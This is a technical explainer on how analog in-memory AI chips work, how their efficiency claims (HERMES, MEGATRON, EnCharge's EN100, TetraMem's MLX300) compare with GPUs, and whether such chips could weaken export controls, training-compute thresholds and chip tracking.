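# Would analog in-memory computing undermine compute-based AI governance?

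## How analog in-memory chips work and what compute-based governance relies on

Analog in-memory computing chips for artificial intelligence (AI) multiply a neural network's numbers in the same memory cells that store them. Ordinary AI chips keep those numbers in memory and move them to a separate processor for each calculation. Compute-based governance regulates the chips and computation that AI needs, through export controls on advanced chips, legal duties that apply once training reaches a certain amount of computation, and schemes for tracking where chips go. Governments and researchers developed these rules with one kind of hardware in mind, the graphics processing unit (GPU), a digital chip that a few companies design and very few factories can make. Whether the rules would still work for analog hardware depends on the physical details of the analog chips and on which properties of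 GPUs each rule relies on.

### Why moving the weights costs so much

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which multiplies a list of input numbers by a table of stored numbers called weights. During training, a computer repeatedly runs examples through the network, works out how much each weight contributed to the error and adjusts all the weights slightly. Inference means running the finished model on new inputs without changing the weights. According to *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (Lemieux and Overton, 2026), training the largest models takes tens of thousands of GPUs running for months, while a single query needs a handful at most. All the queries together can still use more computation than the training run, since a popular model may serve hundreds of millions of people.

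Both activities consist mostly of multiplying a weight by an input and adding the product to a running total. Engineers call this a multiply-accumulate, or MAC, and usually count it as two operations. The arithmetic takes much less energy than fetching the weights. In the energy table that Lemieux and Overton print for chips of the 7-nanometre generation, multiplying two 8-bit integers takes 70 femtojoules (a femtojoule is a millionth of a billionth of a joule). Reading 64 bits from HBM2, a type of high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the GPU, takes 350,000 femtojoules. That read delivers eight 8-bit weights, so fetching each weight takes about 44,000 femtojoules, roughly 600 times the energy of multiplying by it. Even reading a weight from a small memory on the processor chip itself takes about 940 femtojoules, as much as thirteen multiplications.

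The reason is mostly distance. A signal has to charge the wire it travels along, and a longer wire takes more charge. *RPU* (2026), a design study for an inference chip, estimates that moving data across a memory die takes 0.2 picojoules per bit per millimetre, so moving an 8-bit weight one millimetre uses as much energy as more than twenty multiplications. Better transistors do little to reduce this. According to *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026), the energy of arithmetic fell about threefold between the 45-nanometre and 7-nanometre generations, while a read from ordinary off-chip memory (DDR) stayed at around 1,300 picojoules. High-bandwidth memory uses less energy, but fetching a weight from its current version, HBM3e, still takes about 28 picojoules, as much as about 400 multiplications.

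These ratios overstate the problem because one fetch can serve many calculations. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) separates two phases of a language model's work. When the model reads a prompt, it processes all the tokens (word fragments) at once, so each weight is used many times and arithmetic is often the limit. When it writes its answer, it produces one token at a time, and the limit is how fast the weights arrive from memory. Operators reduce this problem by batching, or running many users' requests through the same weights together. If a hundred requests share each fetch, the HBM2 figure drops to about 440 femtojoules per multiplication, which is six times the energy of the arithmetic instead of 600 times. The potential saving from an analog chip is therefore much smaller in a busy data centre than the raw ratio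 suggests, and larger in a laptop that serves one person.

### A crossbar, step by step

A digital computer represents a number as a string of bits. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) defines an analog computer as one that represents a number by the size of a physical quantity, such as a voltage or a current. The standard analog in-memory circuit is the crossbar, a grid of horizontal and vertical wires with a memory cell at every crossing. *Advanced Technologies* (Emer and Sze, 2026), a lecture from an MIT course on deep-learning hardware, explains how the crossbar works using two laws of school physics.

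Before any calculation, the operator writes the weights into the cells. Each cell's conductance (the inverse of its resistance) represents one weight. A digital-to-analog converter then turns each input number into a voltage and applies it to one row of the grid. By Ohm's law, the current through a cell equals voltage times conductance, so each cell multiplies its input by its weight. All the cells in a column feed the same wire, where their currents add up by Kirchhoff's current law. An analog-to-digital converter (ADC) at the end of each column turns the total current back into a number.

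In this example, a grid has two rows and two columns. A conductance of 10 microsiemens represents a weight of 1, and 0.1 volts represents an input of 1. The inputs are 1 and 2.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1: input 1, at 0.1 V | weight 1 (10 µS) gives 1 µA | weight 2 (20 µS) gives 2 µA |
| Row 2: input 2, at 0.2 V | weight 3 (30 µS) gives 6 µA | weight 1 (10 µS) gives 2 µA |
| Current at the foot of the column | 7 µA, read as 7 | 4 µA, read as 4 |

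Calculating by hand gives the same answer: 1×1 + 2×3 = 7 and 1×2 + 2×1 = 4. The grid has done four multiply-accumulates in one step without moving any weights. A grid of a thousand rows and a thousand columns would do a million in one step if it could use every row and column at once. Emer and Sze explain that in practice it often cannot, because the ADC can distinguish only a limited number of current levels, small differences between cells add up along a column, and the converters take up space.

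Real crossbars differ from the example in other ways. Conductance is never negative, while weights often are, so designers build the grids in pairs and subtract one output from the other. A single cell typically holds between one and four bits, so an 8-bit weight takes several cells. The answer is also approximate. Bridarolli, Zucchelli and colleagues (2025), in *3-D Vertical Resistive Switching Random Access Memory (3D-VRRAM) With Multilevel Programming*, ran 100 such multiplications on laboratory arrays of three by three cells and compared the currents with exact arithmetic. The average error was about 7.5%, enough to move the 7 in the example by half a unit. A small university prototype is weak evidence of how accurate a commercial product would be, but analog chips in general have this kind of error. Ulmann and colleagues note that cells differ from one device to the next and may drift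 with time, so the weights in the grid are never quite the intended ones. They add that engineers therefore have to train, or at least fine-tune, a model on the particular hardware that will run it.

Only part of the chip is analog. A layer of a large model is far bigger than any one grid, so the designer splits it into tiles. *IMC-CLINIC* (Chen, Chen and Verma, 2026) describes how each tile produces a partial sum in analog form, an ADC digitises it, and ordinary digital logic adds the partial sums together. These conversions reduce the energy saving, sometimes severely. Other steps of a language model do not suit the grid at all. According to the survey *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025), analog arrays will probably need either support for more kinds of operation or other processors working alongside them. An "analog chip" therefore combines analog and digital parts, and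 a rule has to account for both when defining what it covers.

### Three families, and some chips that resemble them

The cells in the worked example could be memristive devices, which store a value as electrical resistance. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) describes the main types. Resistive memory (RRAM) forms or breaks a thin conducting filament inside an insulator. Phase-change memory (PCM) uses heat to switch a material between a crystalline state and a disordered one, which differ greatly in how well they conduct electricity. The best-known example of PCM is IBM's research chip HERMES, which has 64 cores of PCM cells.

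Flash memory, the kind in a USB stick, instead traps charge inside a transistor, and the trapped charge sets how much current the transistor passes. The American company Mythic builds its processors on flash cells. Flash and memristive designs both keep the weight in the cell when the power goes off, but changing it is slow and wears the cell out, so they suit a model that someone loads once and then uses for a long time.

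Charge-domain designs add up charge on capacitors instead of current through cells. In the version that Emer and Sze present, each bit of a weight is stored in SRAM, the fast memory used in modern processors. The cell multiplies that bit by an input bit and stores the result as a voltage on a small capacitor. When the circuit connects the capacitors, their charge evens out. Two equal capacitors at voltages V₁ and V₂ settle at ½(V₁ + V₂), which is the sum scaled by a known factor. EnCharge AI, headed by the Princeton engineer Naveen Verma, makes the capacitors out of the chip's metal wiring. Verma told eeNews Europe in *CEO interview charge based in memory compute at Encharge AI* that their behaviour therefore depends only on geometry, which chipmakers control well.

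SRAM takes up a lot of area per bit, so a large model does not fit on the chip and its weights have to come from outside. In *The 1000X Play for 2035?*, EnCharge's chief technology officer, Gopalakrishnan (2025), describes the design as "not weight stationary", meaning that weights pass through the array much as they pass through a digital chip. The company's EN100 card accordingly carries 32 gigabytes of ordinary memory, as Flaherty reports in *PCIe cards tap analog in-memory compute for low power AI inference*. The argument that analog chips avoid fetching weights from distant memory therefore applies fully only to designs that keep the whole model in their cells. A charge-domain chip saves on arithmetic and on data movement within the chip, but much of the off-chip traffic remains.

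Several other kinds of chip go by similar names:

- Digital in-memory chips place ordinary digital arithmetic in or beside the memory. Their results are exact and anyone can count their operations as on a GPU. Samsung's HBM-PIM, which puts small processors on the memory die, belongs here. Ma and Patterson keep the term "processing-in-memory" for such single-die designs and complain that recent papers also use it for processors on a separate die nearby.
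- Photonic chips compute with light instead of electric current or charge. Some of them are analog, but they need different components and raise their own manufacturing questions.
- Spiking chips pass brief pulses between circuits modelled on neurons. Two of the most advanced, Intel's Loihi 2 and SpiNNaker2, are wholly digital.

The word "neuromorphic" (brain-like) is an especially poor guide to whether a chip is analog. Katti and colleagues use it for both Loihi 2, which does exact digital arithmetic, and HERMES, an analog crossbar machine. A rule for "neuromorphic chips" would cover both and miss EnCharge's analog chips.

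### Why governments regulate AI through its hardware

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for compute-based governance. The argument has two steps. The first is that what AI systems can do depends heavily on computing power, or "compute". The compute used to train notable models had grown by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years, doubling about every six months, and developers paid for it because larger training runs reliably produced better models. This claim holds for general-purpose models at the frontier but is weaker elsewhere. For example, AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4-class models took.

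The second step is that governments can control compute. Data and algorithms are information, which costs almost nothing to copy once published. Talent is hard to measure, and free societies limit the state's power to direct it. Compute, by contrast, is a physical good, and Sastry and colleagues attribute four properties to it.

Compute is detectable because frontier AI needs thousands of specialised chips in large buildings with heavy power and cooling. For example, a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it, and two users cannot have the same computing time. It is also quantifiable because an inspector can count chips, look up their operations per second, and estimate from these how much computation a training run took.

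The fourth property is a concentrated supply chain. Chips are made in factories called fabs, and each generation of manufacturing technology is called a node and named in nanometres. The numbers once referred to the size of features on the chip. Ulmann and colleagues point out that they no longer match any physical dimension, though a smaller number still means a more advanced process. Many fabs, including Chinese ones, compete at mature nodes, roughly 28 nanometres and above, but very few operate at the advanced end. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the contract market at 10 nanometres and below, and Samsung had the rest. A single Dutch firm, ASML, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns. Sastry and colleagues add that this concentration strengthens the other three properties, because chips are easier to count, find and withhold when they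 all come from one or two places. If analog hardware made the supply chain less concentrated, it would therefore weaken the other properties somewhat too.

### Which rule depends on which property

Three instruments put the argument into practice, and they rely on the four properties to different degrees. Export controls forbid selling certain chips, and the machines that make them, to certain countries without a licence. Training-compute thresholds attach duties such as reporting or safety testing to any model trained with more than a set number of operations, such as the 10²⁶ in the American executive order of October 2023, since revoked. Chip tracking would record who owns each advanced chip and where it is, though it so far exists more in proposals than in law.

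| Instrument | Properties it depends on most | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Concentrated supply and excludability, plus a measurable chip so that the rule can say which ones it covers | A capable chip that fabs in the target country can make, or one whose speed the rule's formula does not capture |
| Training-compute thresholds | Quantifiability, plus detectability to catch developers who do not report | Training on hardware whose operations have no agreed count |
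| Chip tracking | Concentrated supply, so that a few makers can register every chip, plus detectability to check the register | Many small makers, or data centres too modest to notice |

An analog shift could weaken one of these properties and leave another intact. Mythic's next processor, due in 2027, combines an analog die with a digital die that controls it. According to Mythic's *ANALOG ERA, sCALED UP*, GlobalFoundries makes the analog die, which has 30 million computing cells and 4,096 ADCs, at 28 nanometres, a mature node. TSMC makes the digital die at 5 nanometres, so supply-chain concentration remains for that die but not for the analog one. EnCharge's technology needs no special manufacturing steps and, by the company's account, gains from moving to finer nodes, which would tie it to the same few fabs as a GPU. But its sums are still analog, so anyone applying a rule that weights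 operations by their number of bits has to decide how many bits to count for an approximate result. Excludability hardly changes in either case, because both products are physical hardware that somebody has to ship and that the holder can switch off.

The effect on detectability is less clear. If a new chip did the same work with a tenth of the energy, the 25-megawatt cluster would become a 2.5-megawatt one and be much easier to overlook. But because computation would cost less, the operator may well buy ten times as much of it, which would bring the cluster back to 25 megawatts and make it as conspicuous as before.

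Sastry and colleagues consider unfamiliar hardware in a footnote. They judge neuromorphic chips useful mainly for inference and likely to need the existing silicon supply chain in the short term, and they call optical computing mostly speculative. They conclude that new hardware would not remove the need for computing power. That is surely right, but it supports only the first step of their argument. AI could still need enormous amounts of computation while that computation became harder to count or the chips became easier to make domestically.

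They also address efficiency gains in general, which could come from a better GPU as much as from a crossbar. They argue that greater efficiency lets more people reach any given level of capability, but that as long as more compute keeps producing better models, the few developers with the most compute will still build the most capable ones. For analog hardware, this argument depends on the regulated companies getting the new chips too. A country under export controls that learned to make good analog chips first, at manufacturing nodes it already has, would gain on everyone else, and the most capable models could end up beyond the regulators' reach.

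The effect on governance also depends on whether analog chips are used for training. The survey *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* finds analog arrays well suited to inference, where the weights stay fixed, but considers training harder because it changes the weights constantly and tolerates errors less well. If analog chips took over only inference, training-compute thresholds would work almost as they do now, since developers would still train on digital machines. Export controls and chip tracking would still be vulnerable. Ulmann and colleagues report that, at scale, inference can account for more than 90% of a model's total energy and cost, so a country that could supply its own inference chips would meet most of its need for AI hardware even if it trained no models on them.

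## Checking a performance claim for an analog chip

How much of its need for inference hardware a country could meet with analog chips depends on how well the chips perform, but the published figures are hard to compare. Chik (2026), in *Chinese team's brain-mimicking chip 'up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU'*, reports a gain in speed, while EnCharge claims up to twenty times the performance per watt of its rivals. Both claims may be true of some test, but neither shows how much less energy a language model would use.

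The usual measure of efficiency is trillions of operations per second (TOPS) per watt. A watt is one joule per second, so a chip that reaches 1 TOPS per watt uses one picojoule for each operation, and a chip that reaches 24 uses about 42 femtojoules. To compare two such figures, a reader needs to know whether engineers measured each one on a working chip, how many bits the numbers had, what the chip was computing, which digital chip served as the comparison, and how much of the analog chip the figure includes.

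### What was tested, and against what

Many published figures are targets or simulation results. The American company TetraMem gives a figure of more than 50 to 80 TOPS per watt for its MLX300 processor, which is a design target according to Peddie (2026), in *TetraMem 12nm analog chip*. TetraMem had only just sent the finished design to the factory, so there was no chip to measure yet. Some papers also compare simulated results with measured ones. *A Reconfigurable Computing In-Memory Macro with Charge-sharing-based Weighted Accumulator* (2026) compares a simulation of its own finished layout with measurements of five chips built by other groups. Even a working chip may not show whether a claim is true. SK hynix, TetraMem and the University of Southern California built a memristive chip with promising efficiency but did not demonstrate its full potential, according to Shilov (2026), in *SK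 hynix and TetraMem collaborate on experimental chip to bolster energy efficiency*.

Precision can change a figure even more. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers involves 8 × 8 = 64 products of single bits, so counting single-bit products gives a number 64 times higher than counting 8-bit multiplications. In *IMC-CLINIC*, Chen and colleagues convert the figure for a charge-domain array from the 8,161 TOPS per watt its designers reported at 1 bit to 127.5 at 8 bits. A digital 8-bit multiplier from the same 28-nanometre generation reaches 5.13, so the analog array is about 25 times more efficient. Without the conversion, it would appear to be about 1,600 times more efficient. The simulated design in *A Reconfigurable Computing In-Memory Macro* likewise reaches 1,023 TOPS per watt with 1-bit inputs and 2-bit weights, but 8.4 with 7-bit inputs and 4-bit weights.

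The workload may not be a neural network. Chik's chip, for example, models brain structures. The Chinese company Anatrix says its AX100 solved a matrix equation in under 100 nanoseconds (Global Times, *Chinese firm unveils world’s first fully integrated analog chip*, 2026). Solving an equation means finding the unknown inputs that produce a given output, whereas running a model means multiplying known inputs by known weights, so a chip that does the first well may do the second poorly. Even when the workload is a neural network, efficiency depends on the data, because a cell uses little energy when its input is zero. The designers of one recent RRAM chip reported 113 TOPS per watt when 55% of the inputs were zero and 170 when 90% were.

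A performance multiple also depends on which chip is used for comparison, and how old it is. Wong, Feinberg and Ghose (2026) report in *DARTH-PUM* that their hybrid design runs a language model with 111 times less energy than the baseline, but that baseline is another analog accelerator, which sends all its non-matrix work to an ordinary processor. The result largely reflects the energy saved by avoiding that back-and-forth, and it doesn't show how the design compares with a GPU. Chik's multiple is relative to a GPU, but it is Nvidia's A100, from 2020. By Nvidia's specifications, the A100 manages about 1.6 TOPS per watt at 8 bits and the B200, from the later Blackwell generation, about 4.5, so a rival's efficiency advantage looks almost three times larger against the A100 than against the B200.

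### Why converters take so much of the energy

A performance figure for the array alone may leave out the analog-to-digital converters (ADCs), which often use more energy and chip area than any other part. They use so much because they have to digitize the sum of many products, which has more bits than any single product.

In a column of 512 rows with 8-bit inputs (0 to 255) and 4-bit weights (0 to 15), one product can be as large as 3,825, which takes 12 bits. Adding 512 (2⁹) of them can add nine more bits, so the exact sum needs 21 bits. The ADC at the foot of the column keeps perhaps 8, which gives it 256 levels. If these levels cover the whole range from 0 to 1,958,400, they are about 7,650 apart, twice the largest single product. One cell could then go from contributing nothing to contributing its maximum without changing the reading.

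The loss is worse than this suggests because the sums rarely use the whole range. Chen, Stouraiti and Verma (2026) explain in *SMART-AIMC* that when the rows vary independently, the largest possible sum grows in proportion to the number of rows, but the typical spread grows only with the square root of that number. Suppose each of the 512 products is either +1 or −1. The total can range from −512 to +512, but about two-thirds of the time it is within 23 of zero. An 8-bit ADC that covers the full range has steps of 4, so most readings fall on about a dozen of its 256 levels.

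The obvious remedy is a finer ADC, and its energy cost rises steeply. *Benchmarking and modeling of analog and digital SRAM in-memory computing architectures* (2023) uses this estimate for one conversion at *b* bits and a supply voltage *V*:

E = (100 fJ × *b* + 1 aJ × 4^*b*) × *V*²

An attojoule (aJ) is a thousandth of a femtojoule (fJ). Up to about 10 bits the first term is larger, and an extra bit adds fairly little. Beyond that the second term takes over, and each extra bit comes close to quadrupling the energy. Kavishwar and Shanbhag (2025), in *Compute SNR-Optimal Analog-to-Digital Converters for Analog In-Memory Computing*, give the same rule of a factor of four per bit for converters whose limit is electrical noise. One more bit halves the size of a step, so the noise voltage has to halve as well, and that takes a capacitor four times as large, with four times the charge. At 1 volt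 the formula gives these values for the example column:

| ADC resolution | Energy per conversion | Divided among 512 multiply-accumulates |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 0.87 pJ | 1.7 fJ each |
| 10 bits | 2.0 pJ | 4.0 fJ each |
| 12 bits | 18 pJ | 35 fJ each |
| 21 bits | 4.4 µJ | 8.6 nJ each |

A digital 8-bit multiplication at 7 nanometres uses 70 femtojoules. A 12-bit ADC alone would use half as much energy as that multiplication, and a 21-bit ADC would use over 100,000 times as much, so nobody tries to keep the exact sum.

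An 8-bit ADC seems to add very little energy per multiply-accumulate, but only if one conversion is enough for all 512 products. Many designs store a single bit per cell and feed in the inputs one bit at a time. Each sum then fits in about 10 bits, so an 8-bit ADC loses much less of it. But a 4-bit weight now takes up four columns and an 8-bit input takes eight steps, which makes 32 conversions for the same 512 products. The ADC's energy rises from 1.7 to 54 femtojoules per multiply-accumulate, not far below that of the digital multiplication the analog array was supposed to replace. Designers can therefore spend energy on a few fine conversions or on many coarse ones. In the recent chips that Kavishwar and Shanbhag surveyed, ADCs used up to 60% of the total energy.

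The number of rows involves a similar compromise. Andrulis, Chen and colleagues modelled four versions of one accelerator in *Modeling Analog-Digital-Converter Energy and Area for Compute-In-Memory Accelerator Design* (2024), ranging from one that added 128 values and read the sum with a 6-bit ADC to one that added 8,192 values and used a 9-bit ADC. Longer columns saved energy on large layers because each conversion covered more work. Small layers had too few values to fill the longer columns, so the ADC's extra resolution was wasted. Over a whole image-recognition network, the two middle versions, which added 512 and 2,048 values, used the least energy.

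Converters, or at least the ways of using them, can still improve. Kavishwar and Shanbhag place the ADC's levels where the sums usually fall and let it clip the rare extremes. For a 256-row column of 1-bit numbers, they needed three fewer bits than earlier methods and still got a more accurate result. *Investigating Energy Bounds of Analog Compute-in-Memory with Local Normalization* (2026) also lowers the required resolution, by rescaling numbers in small groups before adding them. Both results come from circuit models, but they are a reason not to treat today's converter overhead as a permanent limit. Resolution can only go so low, though. In the simulations behind *SMART-AIMC*, using 8-bit ADCs for the less sensitive parts of a language model ruined its output, while using 9-bit ADCs there left it usable.

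### What the rest of the chip does to the saving

Even a perfect analog array saves energy only on the work it does. Suppose that multiplication takes 80% of a digital chip's energy and that an analog array does it with one-twentieth of the energy. The new total is 0.20 + 0.80/20 = 0.24 of the old one, so the chip as a whole improves by a factor of about 4.2. If the array used no energy at all, the factor would still be only 5. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.

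*SMART-AIMC* estimates how much of the saving remains across a whole chip. Chen and colleagues based the energy use of their analog array on measurements of the same type of charge-domain circuit that gave the 25-fold advantage above. They simulated a complete 28-nanometre accelerator, including memory, wiring and digital units, as it read a 2,048-token prompt with Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter language model. With ADCs precise enough to come close to digital accuracy, the layers that use stored weights reached 16.9 TOPS per watt, compared with 2.42 for the same accelerator with digital multipliers. This reduced the advantage to a factor of 7.

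That factor excludes the attention calculations, which multiply freshly computed numbers together and so have no stored weights for the array to use. These and the other digital steps made up only 8% of the operations but ran at 1.24 TOPS per watt. From the published figures, one block of the model would take about 398 millijoules on the all-digital version, 343 for the weight layers and 55 for the rest. The analog version cuts the weight layers to 49 millijoules but still uses 55 for the rest, so the total falls to 104, an improvement of 3.8 times. More than half of that remaining energy goes to the 8% of operations that stayed digital.

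A factor of 3.8 is still a large saving, and it isn't specific to a weak design, since Verma, one of the three authors, runs EnCharge. But Chen and colleagues built the digital version as a counterfactual to isolate the effect of the array, and they say it does not represent an independently optimised commercial chip. Both versions are also at 28 nanometres, whereas a GPU maker would use a much newer node. So 3.8 is a reasonable estimate of what this kind of analog array contributes when everything else stays equal, but not of its lead over a commercial GPU.

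### Two research chips, measured

IBM's HERMES, a 64-core phase-change chip built at 14 nanometres, is the best-documented early case. *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory* (Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues, 2022) reports a measured peak of 63.1 TOPS at 9.76 TOPS per watt, with 8-bit inputs and outputs. Later papers usually cite this figure, which comes from a fast mode that does each multiplication in one pass. Phase-change cells conduct slightly differently depending on the direction of the current, so a more accurate mode handles positive and negative numbers in four separate passes. IBM's team used the accurate mode, which achieves 2.48 TOPS per watt, in all their experiments.

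Both figures cover the crossbars and their converters but not the digital circuits that process the results. Le Gallo and colleagues also measured complete layers. One layer of an image-recognition network, with 2,016 × 224 weights, used 1.51 microjoules per input. Each input requires about 0.9 million operations, so the layer ran at roughly 0.6 TOPS per watt. The main layer of an image-captioning network reached about 0.8 TOPS per watt by the same calculation. These layer measurements still exclude the energy used to move data between layers, which went through a separate chip on the test board.

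On a complete layer, HERMES therefore achieved between a twelfth and a sixteenth of its headline efficiency. Digital chips were already more efficient than that. In 2021 Matthew Marinella of Sandia National Laboratories, writing in Electronic Device Failure Analysis, put digital AI hardware at about 1 to 5 TOPS per watt and expected analog hardware to reach 10 to possibly over 100. HERMES was a research chip whose digital units used 16-bit floating point, so a product built on the same arrays could be more efficient.

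Its successors have improved a great deal. Nadalini, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *MEGATRON*, measured 57.5 TOPS per watt on a 28-nanometre phase-change chip of the same name from the University of Bologna, STMicroelectronics and others. The chip was using 8-bit inputs and weights with about 4 bits of precision, and it was running many inputs through the same weights, as happens when a model reads a prompt. Efficiency drops to 18.9 TOPS per watt when the chip processes one input at a time, as happens when a model writes its answer.

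Nadalini and colleagues then estimated how a larger version would run one layer of SmolLM-135M, a small language model. For reading a prompt, the analog array sped up the steps that use stored weights by about 60 times, and a special digital unit sped up some other steps by about 14 times. The layer as a whole ran only about 2.5 times faster, so more than a third of the original time must have gone on work that neither unit handled. For writing text, speed improved 3.3 times but energy efficiency improved 10.5 times, because the version without the array had to fetch every weight from outside the chip. This is the strongest result for analog hardware among these tests, but it rests on a model of a chip that does not exist yet, and the comparison is with MEGATRON's own small digital cores.

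A digital in-memory chip is a fairer comparison for MEGATRON because it also avoids moving weights. Nadalini and colleagues compare MEGATRON with an 18-nanometre digital chip that STMicroelectronics engineers presented in 2023, and find MEGATRON 5.9 times more efficient after scaling both to 1 bit. But they scale the two chips inconsistently. They multiply MEGATRON's 57.5 by 8 and by 4 to get 1,840, but use the digital chip's 1-bit figure, 310. Their table also lists the digital chip at 77 TOPS per watt with 4-bit inputs and weights. Scaling that figure the same way gives 77 × 4 × 4 = 1,232, which reduces MEGATRON's advantage to about 1.5 times. MEGATRON still has the advantages of achieving this at an older node and keeping its weights when the power is off, which the digital chip does not. But much of the benefit that people credit to analog arithmetic comes from computing inside the memory,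 which a digital chip can also do.

### EnCharge's EN100

The EN100 is the best commercial test case because EnCharge has published whole-card figures. According to EnCharge AI's *EN100* page, the laptop version is a 16-nanometre chip on an M.2 card, the small format used for plug-in storage. It offers more than 200 TOPS while drawing up to 8.25 watts, and its 32 gigabytes of memory can deliver 68 gigabytes per second. A workstation card with four of the chips offers about 1,000 TOPS while drawing up to 40 watts, and its 128 gigabytes of memory can deliver 272 gigabytes per second.

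Dividing speed by power gives about 24 TOPS per watt for the laptop card and 25 for the larger one. EnCharge also quotes up to 40 TOPS per watt for the processing cores at 8 bits, and slides by Gopalakrishnan, its chief technology officer, give 150 for the multiply-accumulate circuits alone. Peddie (2026), in *EnCharge brings analog compute to M.2*, attributes the gap between 150 and 24 to data movement, memory and control. All of these figures can be correct, but only the first two describe a complete card.

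EnCharge AI's launch release claims "up to ~20x better performance per watt" than competing solutions but names neither the competitors nor the exact workloads. Gopalakrishnan's slides show where such a multiple could come from. They compare the 150 with scores of 7 to 35 for unnamed rivals, all for the multiply-accumulate circuits alone. The slides advertise an advantage of more than twenty times, but this holds only against the weakest rival, and the advantage over the best is about 4.3 times.

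Comparing whole products is more useful. Hailo's 10H, a digital accelerator, comes on the same type of card as the analog chip, and Nvidia's B200 is a widely used data-centre GPU. The figures for both come from their makers' specifications.

| | EN100 laptop card | Hailo-10H card | Nvidia B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Analog, 16 nm | Digital | Digital, 4 nm class |
| Peak speed | 200 TOPS, number of bits not stated | 20 TOPS at 8 bits, 40 at 4 bits | About 4,500 TOPS at 8 bits, 9,000 at 4 bits |
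| Power | Up to 8.25 W | 2.5 W (typical) | 1,000 W |
| TOPS per watt | 24 | 8 at 8 bits, 16 at 4 bits | 4.5 at 8 bits, 9 at 4 bits |

Peddie points out that EnCharge has not said which number format its 200 TOPS figure is for. If the format is 8-bit, the EN100 is about three times as efficient as the Hailo card and five times as efficient as the B200. If it is 4-bit, those ratios fall to 1.5 and 2.7. Hailo also lists typical power while EnCharge lists maximum power, so the comparison somewhat favors the Hailo card. Even so, a 16-nanometre analog chip that is more efficient than a GPU made several generations later would be impressive engineering, and of some interest to anyone who writes export controls around advanced nodes. Whether those controls cover the EN100 is a separate legal question.

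The EN100 is also unproven so far. EnCharge announced the chip in May 2025, and in November 2026 Peddie still could not find any benchmarks, price, shipments or named customers. All the EN100 figures in the table are EnCharge's own ratings.

When the EN100 generates text, its peak speed also matters less than how fast it can read the model's weights from the card's memory. Peddie calculates that a model with 7 billion parameters at 8 bits requires reading about 7 gigabytes for every token, which limits the laptop card to roughly 10 tokens per second. At two operations per weight, that is about 0.14 TOPS, less than a thousandth of the rated 200, so the analog array would be idle nearly all the time.

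On this measure the EN100 loses its advantage over the GPU. Its memory delivers about 8 gigabytes per second for each watt of the card's power. The B200's delivers about 8 terabytes per second for 1,000 watts, which is the same ratio. At full rated power, the two would generate about as many tokens per joule for a single user, but the B200 could also use each fetch from memory to serve many users. The EN100 would do better at reading long prompts or processing images, where each weight is used in many calculations.

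## Judging whether analog chips can run large models

When the EN100 generates text, it spends nearly all its time waiting for weights to arrive from ordinary memory. An analog chip that stored the whole model in its cells would avoid this wait, but it would need enough cells for every weight, and the cells would have to be accurate enough for the model to keep giving good answers. The chip would also have to handle attention, the part of a language model that computes with numbers that change at every token.

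### Fitting the model into the cells

*Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (Karfakis and Gupta, 2026) calls a chip fully weight-stationary if each block of weights stays in its own array, and partially weight-stationary if the same arrays load one block after another. EnCharge's chips are partially weight-stationary, but flash and memristive chips need room for the whole model because rewriting their cells is slow and wears them out. For models that fit, the paper cites system studies that project 40 to 140 times the energy efficiency of Nvidia's A100.

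Few language models fit on a single analog chip today. TetraMem sent the design of its MLX300, a 12-nanometre chip with resistive memory (RRAM) cells, to the factory in October 2026. According to Peddie, the chip holds up to 64 million parameters at 4 bits each, which is 32 megabytes. An 8-bit weight would take twice the space. Running a larger model means linking many chips.

| Model size | MLX300 chips at 4 bits per weight | MLX300 chips at 8 bits per weight |
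|---|---|---|
| 64 million parameters | 1 | 2 |
| 1 billion | 16 | 32 |
| 8 billion | 125 | 250 |
| 1 trillion | 15,625 | 31,250 |

These are minimum counts, since the layers of a real model never fill the arrays exactly. Linking 125 chips is more feasible than it may seem, because they would exchange only the results of each layer. In a typical 8-billion-parameter model, each layer passes 4,096 numbers to the next for each token, or about 4 kilobytes at 8 bits per number. A digital chip serving one user would have to read 4 gigabytes of weights for the same token.

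The bigger problem is that most of the chips would be idle with only one user. A model of this size usually has 32 layers, so each layer would occupy about four chips. Because a token goes through the layers in order, a single user would keep about four of the 125 chips busy at any moment. An operator could keep the rest busy by serving about thirty users at once, but the owner of a laptop could not. TetraMem is targeting less demanding work in audio, vision and small language models. Its previous chip, the 22-nanometre MLX200, has already passed validation in silicon.

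Stacking memory cells in many tiers, as flash makers already do, would put more cells on each chip. Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025), in *Analog Foundation Models*, expect analog chips built this way to hold billions or even trillions of parameters. To fit a trillion 4-bit weights on 100 chips, each chip would have to hold 10 billion, which is 156 times as many as the MLX300 holds.

Stacking also limits speed, because converters take up so much area that the tiers of a stack would share them and take turns computing. An ordinary "dense" model uses every weight for every token, so the stack would have to work through all its tiers each time. A mixture-of-experts model is a better match. It divides much of each layer into blocks called experts, and a small routing network selects a few of them for each token. Since most experts are idle at any moment, a designer can place them in different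 tiers and lose little speed by activating one tier at a time.

An IBM team led by Büchel simulated this pairing in a 2025 study in Nature Computational Science. In a separate paper, Büchel and colleagues write that the study found up to three orders of magnitude better energy efficiency than GPUs.

No hardware comes close to that design yet. The stacked RRAM that Bridarolli and colleagues measured in 2025 had three tiers and arrays of nine cells, built around holes 5 to 10 micrometres wide. They monitored the stored values for about nine hours, while a product would have to keep them for months or years. They also warn that current leaks through neighbouring cells, so arrays as large as those in flash memory may need an extra selecting device on each pillar, the vertical electrode shared by a column of stacked cells. In the talk *Tile efficiency is not system efficiency*, IBM researchers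 also treat keeping all the weights of a mixture-of-experts model in place as an open issue.

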